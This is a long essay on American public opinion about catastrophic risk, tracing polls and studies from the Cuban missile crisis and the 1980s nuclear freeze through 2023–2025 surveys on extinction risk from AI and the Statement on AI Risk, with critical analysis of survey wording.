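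Much of the conflict between people's memories and NORC's findings may arise because people remember the evening of the speech, while NORC asked about a whole week. A person could lie awake on Monday night and still go to work on Tuesday. The evidence rules out mass panic in these two communities, if panic means that people abandoned their routines, but it leaves open the possibility of a few days of widespread dread.

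Doing nothing doesn't prove that people were calm, since many may have thought there was nothing useful to do. Bunk's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how people who tried to prepare and contacted civil defence officials were disappointed after a decade of official promises. In Michigan, the frightened students rated the influence of public opinion on policy lower than the other students did, and Törnqvist says they tended to withdraw from discussion. They resemble the people in Eberhart's 1946 survey who left the problem of the bomb to the government, except that most of Eberhart's respondents said they weren't worried.

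The frightened students were more cautious about policy and more likely to want the blockade dropped and the dispute handed to the United Nations. Gallup had found a similar pattern nationally in September 1962, when 51% of Americans thought that sending troops to Cuba would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Among those who expected war, 19% favoured an invasion, compared with 36% of those who thought such a war unlikely.

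### National opinion before and after

In August 1962, fewer than 2% of answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem concerned Cuba. News of a Soviet military build-up on the island raised the figure to 24% by late September, a month before Kennedy's speech. It was 25% in a poll Gallup was conducting when he spoke, and peaked at 31% in mid-November. Another 21% of the November answers named the threat of war, the Cold War or atomic war in general.

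Foreign affairs of all kinds made up 72% of the answers in November. Gallup had recorded a higher share only in the weeks before Pearl Harbor. Smith writes, and the Kennedy Library also reports, that the share had more than doubled from 35% in August, but Smith's table gives 35% for June and 51% for August. The rise was still large, and much of it came before the public knew about the missiles.

Gallup also took a quick poll of 553 adults who had heard the speech, and 84% approved of the blockade. According to Smith, no copy of the questionnaire has been found, so it is unclear whether Gallup also asked about the chance of a world war. Smith's table for the five-year question has no reading between September 1961, when 53% said yes, and April 1963, when 24% did. He thinks fear of war probably peaked in the last week of October 1962, but knows of no national data that confirm it.

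Fear of a world war was therefore lower six months after the crisis than it had been a year before it. The crisis probably explains only part of the drop. The 53% was recorded during the tension over Berlin, and on another Gallup question, the share of Americans who saw "much danger" of a world war had already fallen from 49% in the summer of 1961 to 37% in June 1962, before the missiles arrived. In April 1963 only 5% expected a world war within a year. Smith calls this the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s, but Gallup had asked only people who had already said they expected a world war within five years, whereas most of the earlier polls had asked everybody.

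Other answers suggest that the settlement did reassure people. In Illinois, 45% thought the crisis had reduced the chance of war and 28% thought it had increased it. In December 1962, 61% of Americans believed a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible, up from 53% in January, although Gallup had changed the wording slightly. But in February 1963, 59% still considered Cuba a serious threat to world peace.

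People could recover from the missile crisis more easily than from most dangers because it had a clear beginning and end. It began with a speech that four-fifths of the Illinois sample heard, and everyone could follow it in the news until Khrushchev gave way, when it was reasonable to stop worrying. Caplovitz found that better-off and better-educated people seemed to do so fastest. His study provides little evidence about how people live with a danger that builds slowly and has no agreed end, and even in 1962 the weapons remained after the crisis ended. According to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy*, Americans became largely passive about nuclear weapons after 1963 and stayed that way until the late 1970s.

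## The early 1980s: the nuclear freeze and The Day After

Americans began to worry about nuclear war again in the late 1970s, after about fifteen years of less concern. The worry didn't start with a single crisis or end with an announcement, so this period is a better guide to how people live with a lasting danger than the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It is also better documented, because by then psychologists as well as pollsters were studying what people thought about nuclear weapons.

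### Why fear returned

For much of the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union pursued détente, a policy of easing tension through summits and arms treaties. It broke down late in the decade over conflicts in Africa, Central America and Afghanistan. The Soviet Union replaced older missiles aimed at Western Europe with more accurate SS-20s. NATO, the Western military alliance, planned to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles in response. Ronald Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, became president in 1981 and raised military spending.

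Some of Reagan's officials tried to calm people by arguing that a nuclear war would be easy to survive. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt. In a remark that became notorious, he said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it".

It is less clear how many people expected a war. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected nuclear war within a few years. That figure is hard to believe. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) averages the answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The highest yearly average was about 40%, in 1982. It was a point or two lower in 1983, and 22.5% by 1991. These averages mix questions about the next few years with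 questions about the next fifteen, so small differences between years mean little. But if three-quarters of Americans had expected war within a few years, the average should have been higher than 40%.

Surveys on civil defence suggest an even smaller change. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports a national telephone survey of 1,595 adults in which 39% called a nuclear attack likely, up from 29% in 1978. Yet an index of perceived likelihood stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 in six surveys over 24 years. The early 1980s may have been unusual more for how many people organised against a war than for how many expected one.

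### The freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, who ran a small American research institute on disarmament, wrote a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, after which they could reduce their arsenals.

The freeze was much easier to explain than the atomic scientists' plan of 1946, which called for an international agency to own the world's uranium mines. It also let the United States and the Soviet Union keep the bombs they had, so Americans did not have to give anything up on trust. People could also vote for it locally. Activists put freeze resolutions before town meetings, city councils and state legislatures, and in November 1980 voters passed one in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts. In June 1982, a crowd usually put at between several hundred thousand and a million marched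 for disarmament in New York, in what was then the largest peace rally in American history. That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine.

Journalists and churches helped spread the alarm. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) presented nuclear war as an extinction event. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops and several Protestant denominations backed the freeze.

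Support for the freeze was broad but conditional. Overpeck reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans favoured it, and that about as many suspected the Soviet Union would not keep its word. If both figures describe the same public, at least six in ten Americans wanted an agreement that they suspected the Soviets would break. This distrust gave opponents an obvious line of attack, and Reagan used it in July 1982, when he said a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail".

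### What people believed, felt and did

The best summary of opinion in these years is Fiske's 1986 review of more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of adults. Some were unpublished conference papers, and others covered only one city or a group of students. Fiske sorted the findings into beliefs, feelings and actions, and found that the three were not related in the way one might expect.

When researchers asked people what a nuclear war would be like, most described total destruction, and they talked more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Abstract phrases such as "nobody left" were about twice as common as concrete details such as screaming or burns. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human suffering. By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. On average, people in Pittsburgh put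 the odds of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put them at one in two.

Fiske's conclusion that people expected "complete annihilation" is probably too strong. In Nehnevajsa's survey, respondents thought on average that 27% of the population would survive an attack under existing conditions, and 63% believed that the nation could be rebuilt. His interviewers asked many questions about civil defence, which may have encouraged hopeful answers. But people who say "nobody left" to describe a horror may give a different answer when asked for a number.

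People's feelings about nuclear war were milder than their beliefs about it. When interviewers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people named fear, terror and worry, but most seldom thought about it. A mutual freeze had 77% support, with little difference by sex, income or age. People did not support a freeze by the United States alone.

Polls that Powell collected are consistent with the finding that worry was rare, though many people said they were worried when a pollster named the danger. In June 1983, 51% of respondents told Time magazine's pollster that the possibility of nuclear war worried them "a lot", and 60% said so that December. When Newsweek's 1981 poll offered a choice of descriptions, only 18% said that they frequently thought and worried about nuclear war. Time's question measured concern, while Newsweek's came closer to measuring salience. Polls about AI show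 a similar gap.

As for actions, most people took none. They did not write to newspapers or politicians, join an organisation, give money or sign a petition.

Fiske compared the average American to a friend of hers with cancer, who had a one-in-three chance of dying, believed she could do nothing about it, and carried on with her normal life. The comparison makes people's calm look stranger than it was. A one-in-three chance of war over a remaining lifetime of forty years is about 1% a year, and people can live with that without thinking about it every day. Cancer also threatens only the patient, and her doctor keeps reminding her of it.

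### "Fairly unlikely" or an even chance?

Fiske wrote that the average person considered nuclear war within ten years "fairly unlikely". Yet *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites Gallup polls from the end of 1983 in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Fiske took her description from a Gallup poll in which about a quarter of respondents called nuclear war very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest called it very likely or had no opinion. The average person was therefore on the border between "fairly unlikely" and "fairly likely". The scale had no middle option, so someone who thought the odds were even had to choose between likely and unlikely. On a percentage scale,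 the same person could say 50% and be counted among the 52%. This explanation is consistent with a 1983 Roper poll, in which 43% thought a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was fairly or very likely in the next five to ten years.

The lifetime estimates are harder to explain, because nobody can consistently think there is an even chance of nuclear war in ten years but only a one-in-three chance in a lifetime. Gallup asked the whole country about world war, while the one-in-three figure came from Pittsburgh and concerned nuclear war, but most Americans thought the next big war would be nuclear. Some people probably said 50% because they had no idea. If so, the 52% overstates how many really expected a war, although the fall to 29% can still be real.

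### Who acted, and why most people didn't

Fiske found two main differences between activists and everyone else. Activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured it in detail, with bodies and burning buildings. They also believed that citizens could make war less likely by working together and had a duty to try. In addition, their friends and family tended to approve of their activism.

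Freeze activists' opinions were not very different from other people's, since most Americans already wanted a mutual freeze. This helps explain why the movement could be short of members even with the support of three-quarters of the public.

Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, show that fear does not always lead to protest. According to Fiske, they thought nuclear war was likely and could not be prevented, but they expected to survive it and reported little worry.

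| | Think about it often? | Can citizens prevent it? | Could they survive it? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | No | Little or nothing |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | Yes | No | Write to Congress, give money |
| Survivalists | Probably | No | Yes | Build shelters, store food |

Much of the evidence about survivalists in this contrast came from one 1983 study. It is also hard to tell cause from effect. People who think often about nuclear war and believe that action can help prevent it may be more likely to join an antinuclear group. Joining may also strengthen both tendencies, because members receive the group's newsletters and meet others who think protest works.

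The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, explained inaction differently. He used the term "psychic numbing" for a loss of feeling in the face of a horror too large to take in. On this view, most people were deeply afraid but had suppressed their fear, and someone who seemed calm was in some sense unwell.

In the 1981 Newsweek poll, 47% chose the statement that they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds. This appears to support Lifton, and Powell takes it to mean that the public coped by avoiding the subject. But the poll offered only two other statements, one for people who frequently worried and one for people who thought war too unlikely to worry about. Someone who was concerned but mostly busy with work and children had no better option than the statement that 47% chose.

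Fiske thought that researchers who studied nuclear war were too ready to assume that everyone else secretly shared their alarm. She also argued that it was not irrational for people who expected to die in a nuclear war to do nothing about it. One citizen's letter hardly affects whether a war breaks out, and some political scientists doubted that even public opinion as a whole had much influence on foreign policy.

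Powerlessness explains people's inaction better than their calm, since patients who cannot affect their disease still worry about it. Fiske's evidence that people seldom thought about nuclear war explains the calm more simply than the numbing theory, which assumes a hidden fear that surveys cannot detect. That theory is difficult to test because its supporters can count both frightened and unfrightened answers as evidence for it. Fiske granted that nobody had yet done the right study, with long interviews of a representative sample.

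### Nuclear winter and a television film

In the autumn of 1983 Americans received two vivid accounts of nuclear war within three weeks. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan described nuclear winter in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers. He and four colleagues had calculated that a large war could cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and lower temperatures to minus 25°C. Sagan had hired a public relations firm, and he published in Parade weeks before the scientific paper appeared. A box beside the article, headed "Something you can do", suggested writing to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out that this was a small remedy for what might be the end of the species. Four years later, only four in ten of Nehnevajsa's respondents had heard of nuclear winter.

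The film reached far more people. On 20 November the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on the American Midwest and the slow deaths of people who survive the blast. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. Its makers called the film apolitical. They had turned down the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war.

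Both sides expected the film to change minds. Freeze groups obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. The publisher of the conservative magazine National Review predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, had members clear their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers. Hotlines stayed mostly quiet, although one operator in the Washington area said, "We anticipated a panic."

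Dozens of researchers had prepared to measure the film's effects. *Before and After The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes telephone surveys of random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Other teams questioned students, or went back to the same households weeks later.

The clearest result, according to Fiske's summary, was that people thought about nuclear war more, though the effect faded after several weeks. It also appeared among people who had not watched the film, so the surrounding publicity and arguments probably mattered more than the film itself. This fits one of Powell's polls, from 8 December 1983, in which 18% of respondents named nuclear war or arms control as the country's top concern. That was twice the average for that year, although 52% named the economy.

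After the broadcast of *The Day After*, people were more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food and their own survival in a nuclear war, and about the chance of rebuilding the country afterward. Some viewers, especially less educated ones, also reported more worry.

The Day After hardly changed viewers' opinions on policy. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports, from classroom studies to national polls, that found no effect on opinions about arms control or defence spending. Support for a mutual freeze had little room to grow, since 77% of the public already favoured one. The film also didn't argue for any policy, so viewers drew their own conclusions. One couple who supported the freeze told a news programme that the film was a slap in the face for complacent people. A couple who opposed it called the film propaganda to make Americans disarm. George Shultz, the secretary of state,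 went on ABC straight after the broadcast to say that the film showed why the United States had a policy of deterrence. As in 1946, people could agree that nuclear war would be terrible and still disagree about whether the answer was fewer bombs or more.

Studies disagree about whether the film changed people's sense of personal efficacy or their estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. Fiske reports essentially no change in either. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports changes in both, based on surveys of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People's estimates of the probability of war had changed, their sense of personal efficacy had fallen, and fewer wanted to survive a nuclear war. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, and the increase was largest among those who had seen the film.

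That last result doesn't fit well with Fiske's account, which suggests that people who had just lost confidence in action would be less likely to act. Perhaps the rise in salience outweighed the fall in efficacy for a time, or perhaps few people acted on their intentions. Fiske found that people who contacted antinuclear groups after the film mostly wanted information. Overpeck reports that the White House needed a day to count its calls and that ABC received about 1,000, but that is only one call for every 100,000 viewers.

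Before-and-after studies of this kind also lacked an unaffected comparison group, because the whole country had heard about the film. Researchers therefore could not separate its effects from those of other news that month. The polls on worry suggest that other news could matter more. The share of people who worried "a lot" rose by eight points between June and September 1983, during which a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It rose by only one more point between September and December, when Sagan's article and the film came out.

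### The young

Many adults feared that the bomb was taking away children's hope for the future, and many anecdotes supported them. A teacher in Houston said that 95% of the first-year students at a talk on the history of war doubted they would live to 40. In Iowa City, an eighth-grader polled 370 classmates, and 57% felt helpless to do anything about nuclear war. Neither sample was representative of American teenagers, but Fiske notes that many more careful studies also found greater concern among children than among adults. Young people may simply have been more willing to admit their concern.

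Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman had better data, from surveys of high school seniors between 1975 and 1984. According to Powell, their 1986 study found that what others called nuclear anxiety combined nuclear concern, which meant frequent worry about the risk of nuclear war, with nuclear despair, the belief that annihilation was likely and that the human race would probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated, so students who worried often were no more likely than others to despair.

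Concerned students were more interested in government and social issues and more inclined to take part in politics. Despairing students felt worthless and cut off from their communities, distrusted political institutions and avoided politics.

This finding makes a single anxiety score, such as the one from Newcomb's questionnaire, harder to interpret. Newcomb had linked high nuclear anxiety to drug use, low self-esteem and a lack of social support. If Diamond and Bachman were right, the link may have come mainly from respondents who despaired, rather than from those who worried and went to meetings. It is also unclear whether the prospect of nuclear war made teenagers feel worthless or whether teenagers who already felt worthless found it easier to believe that the world would end.

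High school students' reactions to *The Day After* varied as much as adults' did. Some told the New York Times that they would rather die than survive a nuclear war. A class in Denver that had been reading about nuclear winter complained that the film made the bombs look too survivable. Six months later, one senior said the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote, while another student called the film a "flop" that his friends had soon stopped discussing.

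### Saving for a future that might not come

Researchers who asked about letters, donations and petitions found that most people had taken no such action. Economists looked for a less visible reaction. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) proposed that people who see a greater threat of catastrophic war expect a shorter future and so have less reason to save. For example, a worker who thinks there is an even chance of dying in a war before retirement can expect less from a pension.

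Telephone surveys in April and October 1990 gave some support to this idea. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, the more likely people thought nuclear war was, the less likely they were to be saving money rather than drawing on their savings. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett, 1994) found that, for much of the period from 1948 to 1993, national saving tended to be lower when Americans expected war.

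These results are suggestive, but neither method is conclusive. Pessimists in 1990 may have saved less because of some other trait that the surveys did not capture. The historical series covers one country, where expectations of war rose and fell only a few times while inflation, taxes and pensions also changed. If the effect is real, though, some of the people Fiske counted as inactive did nothing to prevent a war but still changed their lives, perhaps without noticing, by spending more and saving less.

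### What the freeze achieved

The movement did not get a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican-controlled Senate blocked it. In 1984 Reagan won re-election in a landslide over Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Press attention had faded by then, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace organisation.

But in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev also signed a treaty to abolish their intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing IIs and SS-20s. Reagan's successor later signed treaties to reduce long-range weapons. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for these agreements.

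Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, gives it a large share of the credit. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later said that officials had seen the movement as a threat to congressional support for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election in 1984. In April 1982, a month after senators introduced the freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Gorbachev said that his new approach to foreign policy had incorporated the demands of antiwar organisations.

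Others give more weight to Reagan's own convictions. He had a horror of nuclear war and believed that the Soviet economy could not sustain an arms race and that an American build-up would therefore force Moscow to negotiate. On this account, he would have sought treaties even without pressure from the marchers.

Some writers credit the film with helping to change Reagan's position. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of autumn 1983, including the broadcast, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan saw the film before the public did and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". But his best-known line against nuclear war dates from a year and a half earlier, and Overpeck finds no immediate change in policy. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and said in public that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

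It is more plausible that the movement influenced how Reagan talked about nuclear war than that it influenced the treaties. He softened his language while the freeze was winning votes, and his advisers admitted that the movement worried them. The treaties came when the American movement was already in decline, and they depended on a Soviet leader who wanted them. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985. His remark about antiwar organisations is evidence that the wider movement influenced him, although he also had good reason to flatter Western protesters. Protesters in Western Europe had held vast demonstrations against the Pershing and cruise missiles but failed to stop their deployment.

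## 2023 to 2025: the warnings that set AI beside nuclear war

People who warned about nuclear war in 1946 and 1982 could point to Hiroshima, but the scientists and executives who warned about AI in the spring of 2023 had no comparable disaster to cite. They used nuclear war to convey how serious the danger might be.

### From ChatGPT to the Statement on AI Risk

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. ChatGPT and the publicity around it probably explain much of the jump in 2023. Pew's question did not mention extinction, but in an early 2023 poll listed by the research group AI Impacts, 55% were worried about AI as an existential threat, and 60% had heard of ChatGPT or something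 similar.

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter that cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked developers worldwide to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. By the end of that month, according to Fortune (2023), he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had both issued several warnings.

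On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were developing the technology.

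### Why the Statement named nuclear war

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said he wanted to make the danger easier to talk about. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* quotes him saying that many experts had been "silently speaking among each other". Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports his view that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

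Neither remark explains the choice of nuclear war, but on Twitter Hendrycks compared the situation to the warnings of Oppenheimer and the other atomic scientists, according to Evincism's *AI Poses Global Extinction Threat Comparable to Nuclear War* (2023).

Governments already spend money to prevent pandemics and nuclear war without knowing how likely either is. Comparing AI to these risks let the signatories ask for the same treatment without agreeing on a probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%.

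The signatories didn't have to agree on a policy either. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed the pause letter, whose proposal would have interrupted their work, but they could sign a sentence that called for no specific action. The atomic scientists of 1946 had offered a plan, but the Statement did not tell readers what to do about AI.

Strictly, "alongside" means only that AI belongs on the same list as nuclear war, not that the two are equally likely or equally bad. But Roose's article in the New York Times described a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", and The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) went further by leaving pandemics out of its headline. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger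 claim than the signatories had endorsed.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, because an executive who says his product might end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful, and talk of extinction can draw attention away from harms the product is already causing. Two months earlier, the same newspaper had complained of a "science fiction-infused marketing frenzy" around ChatGPT and argued that there was more to fear than killer robots.

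Marketing cannot explain all the signatures, however. Hinton had just left his job at Google, and Bengio worked at a university. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter* also lists philosophers, economists, pandemic scientists and nuclear scientists among those who signed, few of whom had anything to sell. The criticism is stronger against the executives, who kept building the systems they had warned about, though some of them may have believed the warning and also welcomed the publicity.

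### YouGov's first poll, and the pause

Pollsters had begun asking about extinction before the Statement appeared. On 3 April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% didn't know. The large sample made random error tiny, but an opt-in sample can still be unrepresentative.

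The question about extinction was the last of three in the poll. One of the earlier questions asked whether AI would become more intelligent than people. The other asked about a pause and mentioned the letter's "profound risks", so respondents had read an expert warning just before the question about extinction. Critics pointed this out online. YouGov ran a second poll a few days later without that preamble, and again 46% were concerned, so the order of the questions does not seem to have produced the result.

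YouGov also checked whether it had exaggerated support for a pause. Its original question mentioned the technology leaders and their fears but gave no opposing argument. In the second poll, it randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three versions of the question.

| Poll | Wording of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | Cites the letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
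| 7–11 April 2023 | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | Cites the letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | Cites the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov's test was too small to support its conclusion that wording had little effect. Each version went to about 330 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of five points. The fall in support for the pause from 69% to 61% in about a week, on identical wording, is harder to explain. The second poll asked about the pause after a series of questions on human extinction, which should have raised support if they had any effect. Perhaps people had heard from the letter's critics by then, or people impressed by the news were already forgetting it.

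Rethink Priorities used a more balanced wording on 14 April and found 51% support for a pause. Support varied by poll, but supporters outnumbered opponents every time. None of YouGov's versions mentioned a concrete drawback for the respondent, such as a delayed medicine or a lead for China, and a pause is easy to support when it seems to have no drawbacks.

### Concern falls back and recovers

Over the next two years, YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) provides the late 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) provides both figures for 2025.

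| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% | 1,112 |

These changes are not much larger than chance could produce. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for June 2025, and the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of nearly 6. The seven-point fall by the end of 2024 and the six-point rise in 2025 are both just outside that margin. The dip is easier to believe because YouGov found it twice, in late 2024 and in March 2025.

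If the dip was real, news coverage is the most likely cause. The first poll came soon after the pause letter. The November 2023 poll came three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, a decision many reports linked to a dispute over safety. By late 2024 the letter and the Statement were no longer news, and Americans had just had a presidential election.

It is less likely that people had stopped worrying about AI in general. In Pew's random-sample surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. People apparently stayed wary of AI in daily life while thinking less about extinction.

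There is also little sign that people became calmer as they learned about AI. Nanji reports that in the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. Careless respondents may account for some of that gap, because those who favour answers near the top of a list would tend to claim both great knowledge and great concern. But even a much smaller gap would not suggest that knowledge is reassuring.

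The recovery in 2025 looks more like a general souring on AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned also rose for deepfakes (from 58% to 63%), dependence on technology (45% to 50%) and the loss of human creativity (44% to 49%). A person who is tired of fake videos may give more negative answers to every question about AI, including the one about extinction.

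Parallel rises in a single pair of polls could also mean that YouGov happened to recruit a gloomier sample in June. But the fear that AI would ruin society had been growing since December, and the respondents were not gloomy about everything. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry was 31%, down from 48% in August 2024. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

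No later poll continues YouGov's series exactly. In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. This figure cannot show whether concern about AI had risen or fallen since June. Concern about AI may have been higher than 41%, because people sometimes report more concern about a specific cause than about a broader category that includes it. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about extinction by AI but only 43% about human extinction in general, presumably because a named cause is easier to picture.

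Concern about AI stayed between 36% and 46% across the series. Americans' expectations of a world war changed much more during the 1950s, but Gallup was asking how likely people thought a war was rather than how worried they were. Worry about nuclear war is a closer comparison, and it rose nine points in the second half of 1983. By that measure, concern about AI changed about as much as concern about nuclear war, but more slowly.

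### Agreeing with the Statement

The most quoted poll on the Statement itself came from the AI Policy Institute, which wanted Congress to act. Daniel Colson founded the institute in 2023 to argue for policies against catastrophic risks from AI, and it planned both to measure public opinion and to shape it. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 American voters from 18 to 21 July. The institute's announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, reports that 70% agreed with the Statement, 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 72% wanted to slow AI down. The announcement is inconsistent about the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, giving 83% in one sentence and 86% in another.

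A sponsor's aims do not make its figures wrong, but the poll's wording is a problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) confirms that the poll used the Statement's exact words. When a pollster reads out a statement and asks people whether they agree, some say yes because agreeing is polite and takes less thought, especially if they had no opinion before. The Statement strengthens this tendency because it takes for granted that AI poses a risk of extinction, names two dangers that almost everyone considers serious, and does not say what would have to be given up. Respondents may therefore feel that saying no means arguing against human survival.

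Other surveys that used the same sentence, or nearly the same one, found less agreement.

| Survey | People asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | 273 students | about 40% |
| Public First | British public | 48% |
| UK government | Several countries | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |

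The 30-point range has several possible causes, including nationality, age and the answer options. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, which 12% chose. If they had all agreed instead, its figure would have been 71%, almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's. Rethink Priorities also asked whether respondents supported the Statement, as well as whether they agreed with it, and got nearly the same result (58%).

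A fairer test would have respondents choose which of two opposing statements is closer to their view. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 59% or the 70% reflects real conviction. The rest of Rethink Priorities' survey suggests that much of the agreement was shallow. About 68% of the public worried at most a little in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 13% put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Worry had hardly changed since April, although the Statement had been in the news that week. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the Statement might not support the policies needed to act on it.

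Among those who disagreed with the Statement, many said that other problems mattered more, and some thought it extreme to compare AI with nuclear war. A person can hold either view and still be concerned about AI, so agreement with the Statement is a poor measure of concern. This may explain why the results for young people seem to conflict. In YouGov's second April poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). Yet Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the Statement among people aged 18 to 24, and Harvard's undergraduates were less favourable towards it than the American public. Perhaps young people feared AI but resented seeing it ranked with nuclear war on a list that left out climate change.

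### "AI will destroy humanity"

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". Most (53%) called the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" likely, with 20% saying "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely" (the figures are rounded). This prediction is a stronger claim than the common summary that AI *could* destroy humanity, which even someone who thought the chance tiny could accept.

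The other answers make it hard to take the 53% at face value.

| Prediction | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% | 37% |
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% | 39% |
| AI will help to solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% | 40% |
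| AI will destroy humanity | 53% | 47% |

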